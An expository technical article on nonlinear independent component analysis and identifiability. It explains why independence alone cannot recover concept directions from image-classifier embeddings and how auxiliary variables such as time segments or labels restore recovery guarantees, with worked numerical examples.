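# Nonlinear ICA, auxiliary variables and the recovery of concepts from image embeddings

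## What would it mean to recover concepts from an embedding?

Concept discovery is the search, without human labels, for directions inside a trained neural network that correspond to properties a person would recognise, such as the colour of a bird's plumage or the length of its wings. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering hidden signals from observed mixtures of them. Nonlinear ICA deals with mixtures that are not weighted sums of the signals, and its main results are theorems on when recovery is possible. It is relevant to concept discovery because an image is a mixture of hidden factors. A modest number of these factors determines many thousands of pixels, and a network turns those pixels into a shorter list of numbers in which the factors may or may not remain separate. If the theorems cover that situation, a direction found without labels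 can be guaranteed to track only one factor.

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) trained a standard image network to classify birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A layer late in the network condenses each photograph into 512 numbers. The part of the network up to that layer is the encoder, and the 512 numbers are the photograph's embedding, a point in a space with 512 axes. A concept direction is an arrow in this space. To score a photograph for the concept, one multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the arrow and adds up the products. On one direction that Leemann and colleagues found, black birds score at one end of the scale and white birds at the other.

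The axes themselves rarely serve as concepts, because a single coordinate typically responds to a combination of several human-interpretable features, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. One therefore has to look for better directions. With labels, the standard method is the concept activation vector, which the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes for the concept "stripes". One feeds the network images with and without stripes, collects the embeddings, fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for "stripes". This requires a labelled set for every concept, which is expensive, and someone must guess beforehand which concepts the network uses. Post-hoc concept discovery uses no labels. The encoder is already trained and stays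 fixed, and the method has to find the directions from the embeddings and the encoder alone.

### Why an entangled direction misleads

Leemann and colleagues motivate their work with a mistake by a widely distributed image classifier, which labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. A conceptual explanation splits the score for "jack-o'-lantern" into contributions from several concepts, and here "darkness" contributed a large share. Most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so the network had apparently learned to treat a dark scene as evidence for a jack-o'-lantern.

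That diagnosis depends on how accurately the direction measures darkness. Suppose the direction labelled "darkness" returns darkness plus half of a second factor, the amount of glowing light. A picture with darkness 1 and glow 2 then scores 2, and half of what the explanation attributes to darkness comes from glow. A developer who added pictures of pumpkins in daylight to the training set would address only half the problem. The original analysis had a milder form of this mislabelling. The unit with the largest contribution was labelled "candles, burning, flame, fire", but on inspection it turned out to respond to very dark images, presumably because people photograph candles in the dark. Leemann and colleagues renamed it for their illustration.

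*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls concept vectors entangled when they also encode other concepts. A vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", in which case any measure of the network's sensitivity to stripes includes its sensitivity to red. One cause is that the usual objectives optimise each concept's vector in isolation, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out. Nothing in the objective for "striped" then penalises the vector for also encoding whatever tends to appear with stripes.

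An experiment in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can get. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained an inserted microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on this artefact, and its correct importance is zero throughout. They then inserted the lens into the test photographs, increasingly often in pictures of melanoma, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The score from a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the concept from a layer's values, rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent of the total importance shared among 18 concepts. Concept activation vectors gave the lens a score that fluctuated but stayed high. Part of the error comes from assuming that the network uses the information a layer contains, which is a separate mistake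 from choosing a bad direction. Still, these methods gave wrong scores on correlated data even with labels for every concept, and an unsupervised method has less information to work with.

### The model

To ask whether a direction is right, one needs something for it to be right about. The usual set-up posits K hidden factors, the sources, written z = (z₁, …, z_K). For a bird photograph these might be wingspan, beak length and plumage colour. An unknown function g, the image generator, turns the sources into an image x = g(z) with far more pixels than there are sources. The encoder f then gives the embedding e = f(x). Chaining the two functions gives the composite map h = f∘g, so that

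e = f(g(z)) = h(z).

Anyone with the network can compute f, but nobody has access to g, or therefore to h, which a concept discovery method must undo. In ICA, the function that maps the sources to the observations is called the mixing, which is g when the observations are images and h when they are embeddings. The sources may be correlated. Leemann and colleagues mention height and weight, and the wing and head colours of birds, as pairs that seldom vary independently.

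The idealised set-up assumes that a definite list of sources exists and, in the simplest version, that the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are sources. The bird network's embedding has 512 coordinates, and Leemann and colleagues searched it for 30 directions without knowing how many factors the photographs contain.

### Identifiability and its grades

A statistical model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write the condition for parameters θ as

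P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for all x ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂,

and illustrate it with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. Now let a computer simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads whenever the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same tosses as a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, and no quantity of tosses will separate them. A better algorithm does not help either, since the defect belongs to the model and not to the method of estimation. Interpreting an estimate of μ in such a case is, as Hyvärinen and colleagues put it, futile.

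For concepts, the parameters are the hidden sources and the map that mixes them. The data can't determine these uniquely, because nothing in it fixes the order of the sources or their units, such as whether wingspan is in centimetres or inches. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery up to a stated ambiguity, and three grades of ambiguity are common. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) illustrates them with an electrical circuit whose sources are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

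| Recovery up to | What comes back | Circuit example |
|---|---|---|
| permutation and scale | each source times a constant, in unknown order | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
| a separate nonlinear function of each source | each source on an unevenly stretched scale, in unknown order | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |
| a linear map | weighted sums of all the sources, with unknown weights | A(T, R, I, V), with A an invertible matrix |

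Recovery up to permutation and scale is the strictest of these grades and a special case of the other two. If each source is recovered up to its own nonlinear function, every recovered coordinate still concerns one concept, and only the size of a change is hard to interpret. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention nonlinear models in which one recovers only the square of each source, which also loses its sign. Recovery up to a linear map, or linear identifiability, preserves all the information about the sources, but none of the coordinates need correspond to a single source.

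Much of the confusion about concepts in embeddings comes from assuming that linear identifiability gives each concept its own coordinate. A common test trains a linear probe to predict a known source from the embedding and reports how much of the variance the prediction explains. A perfect score is compatible with complete entanglement because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, this measure cannot distinguish a general linear map from a permutation and rescaling. The probe succeeds because it is trained on labels, which determine the weighted sum of coordinates it uses. The distinction also matters for steering, which changes a network's behaviour by pushing its internal values along one direction. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that under linear identifiability the single coordinate most correlated with a concept can blend several concepts, so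 pushing it may change them all.

### The criterion for success

A discovery method that looks for directions returns a matrix M whose rows are the concept directions, so that Me is the list of concept scores for an image. Leemann and colleagues count the method as successful if it is guaranteed that

Me = PSz for every z,

where S is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, which rescales each source, and P is a permutation matrix, which reorders them. This is recovery up to permutation and scale. It can hold only if the embedding represents the sources linearly in the first place, e = Dz for some invertible matrix D, because otherwise no choice of M would work. The condition may hold merely in one region of the embedding space if one wants to explain only images from that region.

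Two sources suffice to see the criterion at work. Let z₁ be whiteness of plumage and z₂ wingspan, and suppose the encoder happens to produce

e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + z₂.

The directions (1, −1) and (−1, 2) recover the two sources, since e₁ − e₂ = z₁ and −e₁ + 2e₂ = z₂. The directions (−3, 6) and (1, −1) work equally well, since they return 3z₂ and z₁. Taking the two axes as concepts fails, even though the embedding contains all the information about both sources.

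The example also shows that "the direction of a concept" can mean two things. When whiteness increases by one unit, the embedding moves by (2, 1). To read whiteness off the embedding, one must take its dot product with (1, −1), which ignores any movement caused by wingspan. These two directions are parallel only when the encoder stores the sources at right angles to one another. In what follows, a concept direction is a row of M, the direction used to read the concept.

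### The same answer and the right answer

A discovery method can return the same concepts on two runs without those concepts being correct. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. Statistical identifiability means that any two optimal solutions agree with each other, up to a stated class of simple transformations. Structural identifiability means that every optimal solution agrees with the hidden quantities that generated the data, again up to such a class. The paper describes representations with this second property as "consistently 'correct'".

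If we fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, least squares gives the same line every time, provided there is enough data. The slope is therefore statistically identifiable, but repeating the fit will never reveal the curve. Agreement between solutions is necessary for recovering the truth but not sufficient, because the solutions can all be wrong in the same way.

The two notions come from different fields, the statistical one from mathematical statistics and the structural one from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl discussed it in 1950. According to Nelson and colleagues, ICA helped blur the distinction between them. Results for linear ICA generally assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, and under that assumption a unique answer is also the true one. The assumption is much harder to justify for photographs passed through a large network.

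Some popular methods lack even the weaker property. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can arrive at very different dictionaries. Such instability is good evidence against a method, since at most one of two incompatible dictionaries can be the true one. Stability is weaker evidence in a method's favour, but one can check it directly without knowing the sources, unlike the structural criterion Me = PSz.

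### Linear ICA, and the two problems

The classic case in which the structural goal is attainable is the cocktail-party problem. Several people talk at once in a room with as many microphones as speakers. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on unknown distances. The recordings are x = Az, where the matrix A and the voices z are both unknown. Linear ICA recovers the voices by assuming that they are statistically independent and that their amplitudes do not follow a Gaussian distribution. This works, roughly, because a sum of independent signals looks more Gaussian than the individual signals do. One can therefore search for the weighted combinations of recordings that look least Gaussian, and each of these is a single voice. Linear ICA cannot determine the loudness of each voice or the numbering of the speakers, so it too recovers the voices only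 up to permutation and scale.

If h is linear, each coordinate of an embedding is a weighted sum of the sources, e = Dz, like the signal from one of the microphones. The task is then to find M without knowing D. Linear ICA can do this when the sources are independent. For correlated sources, Leemann and colleagues propose using regularities in how images form.

But h may also be nonlinear, and then a linear map may be unable to recover the sources. Suppose the encoder produces e₁ = z₁ and e₂ = z₂ + z₁². Any direction that picks up wingspan z₂ must give some weight to e₂, so it also picks up the square of whiteness, z₁², which no multiple of e₁ can cancel. No matrix M therefore satisfies the criterion, although a nonlinear function could easily extract both sources. Guaranteeing recovery in this case requires a theorem about nonlinear mixing, and such a theorem may establish only linear identifiability,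 which leaves an unknown matrix to undo.

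## Why can independence alone not undo a nonlinear mixing?

Linear ICA extends naturally to a nonlinear mixing by allowing any smooth, invertible function in place of a weighted sum. Finding a function of the embedding whose outputs are independent is then not enough to recover the sources, because such functions exist for practically any data and infinitely many of them return mixtures of the sources. The statistician Georges Darmois provided the construction behind this result in 1952, as Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues recount, and Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in their 1999 paper *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*.

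### The Darmois construction

Children's heights and weights are correlated. A doctor can replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height, so that a child at 0.9 outweighs 90 per cent of equally tall children. At every height, a tenth of the children fall into each tenth of this scale. Knowing a child's height therefore gives no information about the percentile, so height and percentile are independent.

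The Darmois construction applies the same step to any two observed variables. For embedding coordinates e₁ and e₂ it returns

y₁ = P(E₁ ≤ e₁) and y₂ = P(E₂ ≤ e₂ | E₁ = e₁),

where the capitals stand for the coordinates of a randomly drawn image. A third variable gets its percentile among images that share the first two, and so on. The outputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. No information is lost, since the doctor can work back from height and percentile to weight. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, review the 1999 proof and describe the procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the textbook method that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time by subtracting from each what it shares with the earlier ones.

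This recipe makes no reference to the sources, so it finds them only by chance. Take the nonlinear encoder e₁ = z₁, e₂ = z₂ + z₁² again, with whiteness z₁ and wingspan z₂ independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Among birds of equal whiteness, ranking by e₂ is the same as ranking by wingspan. Starting from e₁, the recipe therefore returns the true sources, y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂.

The order in which an encoder lists its coordinates is arbitrary, however, and starting from e₂ gives a different result. Among birds with a given e₂ of at most 1, whiteness is uniform between 0 and √e₂, and a short calculation gives

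y₁ = ⅔ e₂^(3/2) and y₂ = e₁/√e₂.

A bird with whiteness 0.5 and wingspan 0.5 has the embedding (0.5, 0.75) and the outputs (0.43, 0.58). A second bird with the same whiteness but wingspan 0.25 has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and the outputs (0.24, 0.71). Only the wingspan differs, yet both outputs change. These outputs are exactly as independent and uniform as the true sources, so we cannot use a test of independence to choose between the two orders.

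As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, the construction can start from almost any smooth function of e₁ and e₂, not just a coordinate of the embedding, and produce a second variable independent of it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component. Assuming non-Gaussian sources makes linear ICA possible but does not help here, because once the outputs are uniform, one can stretch each of them separately to follow any distribution, including that of a true source, without having recovered that source.

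Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the outputs are independent even when the sources are not. Height and weight, for example, are correlated, so if they are the true sources, a pair of independent outputs cannot be the right answer. The construction makes the outputs independent whatever the data, so their independence is not evidence about how the data arose.

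### Rotating the sources without a trace

A second counterexample starts from the correct sources and scrambles them in a way that the data cannot reveal. It exploits the one weakness of linear ICA, which is Gaussian sources. Two independent standard Gaussian variables s and t have the joint density

(1/2π) exp(−(s² + t²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the pair leaves this distance unchanged, so the rotated variables have the same distribution and are again independent. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is real and not a by-product of how the proofs work. Linear ICA avoids it by allowing at most one Gaussian source. With a nonlinear mixing that precaution is useless, because one can turn any continuous source into a Gaussian one, rotate, and turn the result back.

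Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the point (0.9, 0.5). The first step replaces each number with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian, which gives (1.28, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees moves this to (0.91, 0.91), since 1.28/√2 ≈ 0.91. Converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.82). In symbols,

y = a(z) = Φ(R Φ⁻¹(z)),

where R is the rotation and Φ, applied to each coordinate separately, is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

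| Sources (z₁, z₂) | Outputs (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The outputs are independent and uniform, like the sources, but each output depends on both sources. If z₁ is whiteness and z₂ is wingspan, then y₁ rises with whiteness and falls with wingspan, while y₂ rises with both. Entangled directions like these make it easy to look at a few white birds and wrongly label y₁ "whiteness".

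The rotation preserves independence only because the sources are first made Gaussian. Rotating the uniform sources directly turns their square into a diamond, and at the tip of a diamond one coordinate fixes the other. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and linear ICA uses this dependence to detect a wrong rotation. If the sources are instead converted to Gaussians, rotated and converted back, the points fill the square evenly and there is no dependence to detect.

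Suppose now that the sources z and the mixing h account for the embeddings. The scrambled sources a(z) account for them equally well if one pairs them with the mixing h∘a⁻¹, because

h(a⁻¹(a(z))) = h(z).

The two models give the same embedding for every image, so more data cannot distinguish them. Rotating the sources by any other angle gives another wrong model that fits equally well, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder or reverse the sources. Even two sources therefore allow infinitely many wrong answers.

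Knowing the exact joint distribution of the sources, including their correlations, would not help. One could convert correlated sources into independent uniform ones by the Darmois construction, apply the map a, and then undo the construction. The result would have the original correlations but still mix the sources. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude more generally that no assumption about the overall distribution of the sources is sufficient to undo the mixing when images are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

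Excluding all these mixtures would still leave a milder ambiguity. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, so are z₁³ and tanh z₂, and a different nonlinear mixing can produce the same observations from them. Without restrictions on the mixing, the sources can therefore be recovered at best up to a separate nonlinear function of each. The criterion Me = PSz is stricter, and no theorem about general nonlinear mixing can guarantee it unless the encoder has already made the relation between e and z linear.

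### Do trained models find the right answer anyway?

Both counterexamples look contrived, and a neural network trained on images might find a simpler solution that happens to be the true one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examined this possibility for the methods that then dominated the field, most of which built on the variational autoencoder. This model condenses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, while training pushes the codes towards a simple distribution, usually independent Gaussians. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that this choice makes matters worse, because even an ordinary rotation of the code then cannot be detected.

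Locatello and colleagues first proved an impossibility theorem. For two or more independent sources with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the joint distribution unchanged and make every output depend on every source, so that

∂aᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

Each such map yields a second generative model with the same distribution of images. A learned code that separates the sources of one model must mix those of the other, and the images alone cannot determine which model is true. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the 1999 result. They add an explicit construction of sources that are completely entangled with the true ones, which also works for distributions without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform.

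They then trained six methods at six strengths of regularisation, the setting that controls how strongly training pushes the codes towards the desired distribution. With 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, they trained 12,600 models, which amounts to about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor. The data sets contain simple images, such as geometric shapes and cars, whose true factors are known. Three of them add random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They used six measures to compare the learned codes with the true factors. One was the DCI score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each coordinate of the code is useful for predicting only one factor.

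The random seed and the regularisation strength mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify them without the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked well on another data set. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), reached the same conclusion with more than 14,000 models on eight data sets.

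Sensitivity to the seed is expected if the training objective cannot distinguish separated codes from entangled ones. But the study is not a clean test of the theorem, because some of the failures may come from not achieving independence in the first place. The methods mostly enforce independence on codes with random noise added by the model, whereas researchers normally use the average code without the noise. As the regularisation grew stronger, the coordinates of the noisy codes generally became less correlated and those of the average codes more correlated, with one method as an exception. The experiments also concerned small models trained from scratch, not directions in an existing encoder. However, a post-hoc method must also choose among candidate answers without labels, and these results give no reason to expect that training alone will resolve this difficulty.

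Locatello and colleagues leave open whether the task can be solved in practice, because real images may have structure that a method can exploit. The method needs assumptions that single out some solutions, and those solutions can be the true ones only if the data satisfy the assumptions.

### Which transformations survive the assumptions?

Squires and Ravikumar provide a way to work out whether a given set of assumptions is strong enough. Suppose two models reproduce the distribution of embeddings perfectly, one with sources z and mixing h, the other with sources z′ and mixing h′. Consider the map

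τ = h′⁻¹∘h,

which sends the first model's sources to an embedding and then back to the second model's sources. It describes everything on which the two models disagree, and it has two properties. Since h = h′∘τ, it connects two mixings that the assumptions allow. And since both models give the same embeddings, it turns the distribution of z into that of z′, so it also connects two source distributions that the assumptions allow.

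Write 𝒯(sources) for all the maps that turn some allowed source distribution into another allowed one, and 𝒯(mixing) for all the maps of the form h′⁻¹∘h with both mixings allowed. Let G be the group of ambiguities that one is prepared to accept, such as reordering and rescaling. The intersection theorem of Squires and Ravikumar states that if

𝒯(sources) ∩ 𝒯(mixing) ⊆ G,

then the sources are identifiable up to G. Conversely, any map that lies in both sets produces a second permissible model, in the same way that a did above. The theorem requires that the allowed mixings be continuous and one-to-one and that the allowed source distributions all cover the same space. It extends an earlier result by Xi and Bloem-Reddy to some mixings that include random noise.

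Several cases covered so far fit this scheme. In the rows on independent sources with a linear mixing, each source has variance 1, which fixes its units.

| Assumed about the sources | Assumed about the mixing | Maps that both assumptions allow |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | linear | every invertible matrix |
| independent | linear | rotations and reflections |
| independent, at most one Gaussian | linear | reordering and changes of sign |
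| independent | any smooth invertible function | every smooth invertible map that can preserve independence, including a |

The first row is linear identifiability and the third is linear ICA. In the last row, the conditions on the mixing rule out no maps, so independence alone must rule out all the unwanted ones, and it is too weak to do so. We can rule out a map such as a either by restricting the mixing so that a no longer connects two allowed mixings, or by restricting the sources so that a no longer connects two allowed distributions.

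The simplest restriction of the first kind is to require a linear mixing. If h and h′ are both linear, then τ is linear too, but the table of outputs shows that a is not. Raising z₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.32 to both outputs. Raising z₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 subtracts 0.32 from the first output and adds 0.32 to the second. A linear map, even with a constant shift, would then send (0.9, 0.9) to (0.50, 1.14), but a sends it to (0.50, 0.97).

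Linearity is a very strong assumption for a function that produces photographs, but the way images form may justify a weaker one. Suppose we require each source, such as whiteness or wingspan, to alter different pixels. A generator with y₁ and y₂ as its sources would violate this requirement, because changing y₁ alone changes both whiteness and wingspan.

One can restrict the sources by using an auxiliary variable. This is an observed quantity u, such as a class label, and the distributions of the sources change with it. Squires and Ravikumar leave this case to future work, but their reasoning also applies here. The mixing is the same for every value of u, so a single map τ has to preserve independence for all values of u.

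Suppose the birds come in two labelled groups. In the first, both sources are uniform. In the second, whiter birds are more common, so z₁ has density 2z₁, while wingspan remains uniform and independent of whiteness. The map a preserves independence in the first group. To test whether it does so in the second, take the four output points whose coordinates are each 0.18 or 0.82. Because a maps a uniform distribution to a uniform distribution, the output density at each of these points equals the source density at the point that a sent there.

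| Output point | Whiteness it came from | Density in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| (0.18, 0.18) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.82, 0.82) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| (0.18, 0.82) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0.82, 0.18) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the outputs were independent, the product of the densities at opposite corners of this square would be the same for both diagonals. It is 0.36 for one and 1 for the other, so the outputs are dependent in the second group, and we can use the label to rule out a as an answer. One extra group is not always enough. If a third source had the same distribution in both groups, as wingspan does, the same rotation could mix it with wingspan without being detected.

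The choice between the two routes matters more when the sources are correlated. If we drop the independence assumption without replacing it, no assumption about the sources rules out any smooth invertible map, so any guarantee must come from assumptions about the mixing alone.

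## What do auxiliary variables add, and what do the theorems require?

In the bird example, a second group of birds exposed a wrong answer that fitted the first group perfectly. Several theorems in nonlinear ICA generalise this idea to other auxiliary variables u, provided that the sources are independent among all embeddings that share a value of u:

p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) × … × p_K(z_K | u).

The mixing e = h(z) can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse, as long as it is the same for every value of the auxiliary variable u. If the sources' distributions change with u in enough different ways, then, up to some ambiguity, only the true sources are independent at every value of u. The theorems differ in what variation they require and how much ambiguity they leave.

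The map from sources to embeddings has an inverse only if the encoder preserves every source. If a network trained to recognise species maps two photographs with different backgrounds to the same 512 numbers, no method can recover the background from those numbers.

### Learning from time segments

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, start from a time series whose statistics change over time, such as a recording of brain activity. They cut it into segments and train a neural network to predict which segment each observation came from. The segment numbers serve as labels, so the data need no manual annotation. After training, they discard the final classification layer and use the K outputs of the last hidden layer as features, r(e) = (r₁(e), …, r_K(e)).

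To see why these features have anything to do with the sources, consider what a perfect classifier computes. From the features it gives each segment u a score w_u · r(e) + b_u, with the score of segment 1 fixed at zero. If the segments are equally long and the data unlimited, Bayes' rule implies that

w_u · r(e) + b_u = log p_u(e) − log p₁(e),

where p_u is the density of the observations in segment u. This density equals the density of the sources times a correction for how much the mixing stretches or squeezes space at that point. The correction comes from the Jacobian of the inverse mixing, its matrix of partial derivatives. Because the mixing never changes, the correction is the same in every segment and cancels in the subtraction. The scores therefore depend only on how the sources' own densities differ between segments.

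The theorem assumes that these densities change in a simple way. For every source and segment,

log p(z_i | u) = λ_i(u) q(z_i) − log Z_i(u),

where q is a fixed function called the statistic, λ_i(u) is a number that depends on the segment, and Z_i(u) makes the density integrate to 1. For Gaussian sources with mean zero, q(z) = −z²/2 and λ_i(u) is the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Putting this into the equation for the scores gives one linear equation per segment. Together they read

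L q(z) = W r(e) + β.

Here q(z) is the list q(z₁), …, q(z_K), W contains the classifier's weights, and β is a constant vector. The matrix L has one row per segment and one column per source, with entries λ_i(u) − λ_i(1).

If the columns of L are linearly independent, one can solve these equations for q(z). This is the variability condition in its simplest form, and it needs at least K + 1 segments because the row for segment 1 contains only zeros. The theorem concludes that

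q(z) = A r(e) + d

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d. The features are thus weighted sums of the q(z_i) with unknown weights, so the classifier has reduced a nonlinear mixing to a linear one.

In simulations with 20 sources, Hyvärinen and Morioka recovered the q(z_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures on which three older methods failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers in the mixing network.

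### An example with three segments

The table below gives the precisions of two zero-mean Gaussian sources in each segment. The last column shows how a 45-degree rotation of the sources, y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, would look in that segment.

| Segment | Precisions of z₁ and z₂ | Difference from segment 1 | Correlation of y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 | 0.6 |
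| 3 | 1, 9 | 0, 8 | −0.8 |

Without its zero row, L is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 8. It is invertible, so the condition holds. The rotation passes the test of independence in segment 1, as Gaussian sources always allow, but fails it in the other two. The log ratios that a perfect classifier computes are

log p₂(e) − log p₁(e) = log 2 − (3/2) z₁²,
log p₃(e) − log p₁(e) = log 3 − 4 z₂².

Here each ratio contains only one source, but an observer who does not know the precisions cannot tell that. With precisions (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 9), each ratio would contain both squares, and the matrix A would have to separate them.

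If the precisions are instead (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the distributions still differ greatly between segments, and a classifier would still beat chance. But the differences (3, 3) and (8, 8) are proportional, so L has rank one and the ratios determine only the sum z₁² + z₂². The two sources have equal variance in each segment, so a rotation changes none of the three distributions and cannot be detected.

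Unequal variances are not enough to prevent this. With precisions (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5) in three segments, an ordinary rotation creates correlations in the second and third. But the differences from the first segment's precisions, (1, 2) and (2, 4), are proportional, so the density ratios between segments depend only on z₁² + 2z₂². Sliding the points along the ellipses on which this quantity is constant, at speeds chosen to keep the density the same everywhere, leaves all three distributions unchanged. The result is a nonlinear scrambling of the sources that fits the data perfectly.

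### True pairs against shuffled pairs

Time-contrastive learning requires segmented data and a particular form of density. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) drops both requirements. The auxiliary variable u can be almost any quantity observed alongside the data, such as time, the previous observation or a class label.

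Their method trains a network to distinguish two data sets. One contains the true pairs (e, u), and in the other each e has a value of u taken from a randomly chosen observation. The network returns the log odds that a pair is true, and its architecture forces these into the form

ψ₁(r₁(e), u) + … + ψ_K(r_K(e), u),

so that each feature interacts with u separately. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the log odds become log p(e | u) − log p(e).

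In the precision example with equally long segments, an embedding produced by z = (0, 0) has densities in the three segments in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, with an average of 2. The odds that a pair is true are therefore 1/2, 1 and 3/2, so the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. The difference between the log odds for segment 2 and those for segment 1 falls by 1.5 if z₁ moves from 0 to 1, and does not change if z₂ does. The network can reproduce this difference for all embeddings only if its features carry the information in z₁².

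The general proof works with derivatives. Write y = r(e) for the learned features and z_i = v_i(y) for the true sources as functions of them. Let ℓ_i(z_i, u) be the log density of source i given u. The Jacobian terms cancel as before, and a perfect network satisfies

Σ_i ψ_i(y_i, u) = Σ_i ℓ_i(v_i(y), u) − log p(z).

Differentiate both sides with respect to y₁ and then y₂. Every term on the left contains only one feature, so the left side vanishes. With ℓ_i′ and ℓ_i″ for the first and second derivatives of ℓ_i with respect to the source, what remains is

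Σ_i [ ℓ_i″ · (∂v_i/∂y₁)(∂v_i/∂y₂) + ℓ_i′ · ∂²v_i/∂y₁∂y₂ ] = c(y),

where c(y) comes from log p(z) and does not depend on u. Only ℓ_i′ and ℓ_i″ do. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the equations for the others removes c(y) and leaves linear equations in 2K unknowns. Given 2K linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero, including the products (∂v_i/∂y₁)(∂v_i/∂y₂). The same holds for every other pair of features, so each source depends on only one feature. It cannot depend on different features in different places, because the Jacobian would have to lose its invertibility where the switch occurs.

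The variability condition for this theorem provides exactly those equations. For every point z there must be 2K + 1 values of u, called u₀ to u₂K, such that the 2K vectors w(z, u_j) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent, where

w(z, u) = (ℓ₁′, …, ℓ_K′, ℓ₁″, …, ℓ_K″).

The theorem also requires the learned features to be a smooth, invertible function of the embedding. It then guarantees that each feature is an invertible function of one source, in unknown order. It requires five values of u for two sources, 61 for the 30 directions that Leemann and colleagues looked for, and 1,025 for 512 sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues say variability is the only assumption that is neither weak nor natural.

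The precision example does not satisfy this version of the condition. Its derivatives are ℓ_i′ = −λ_i z_i and ℓ_i″ = −λ_i, so the first determines the second. The vectors span only two of the four required dimensions, however many segments one adds. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the condition fails whenever each source has a single statistic.

Letting the means vary as well solves the problem. Suppose both sources have mean 0 and precision 1 in one segment, and each of four more segments changes a different one of these four parameters. The four difference vectors are linearly independent at every point. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are also too simple, but this example meets their condition as they state it.

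They prove a separate theorem for sources with few statistics. If each source has m statistics, the theorem requires mK + 1 values of u at which the matrix of differences, now mK by mK, is invertible. It covers the precision example, with m = 1 and three segments, and gives the same result as time-contrastive learning, which is that the squares of the sources are recovered up to an unknown matrix. The ambiguity that Hyvärinen and Morioka found is therefore not specific to their classifier.

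In simulations with five sources, the new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues did not follow the theorem strictly, because they did not force the features to be invertible and they added a final linear ICA step.

### Removing the leftover matrix

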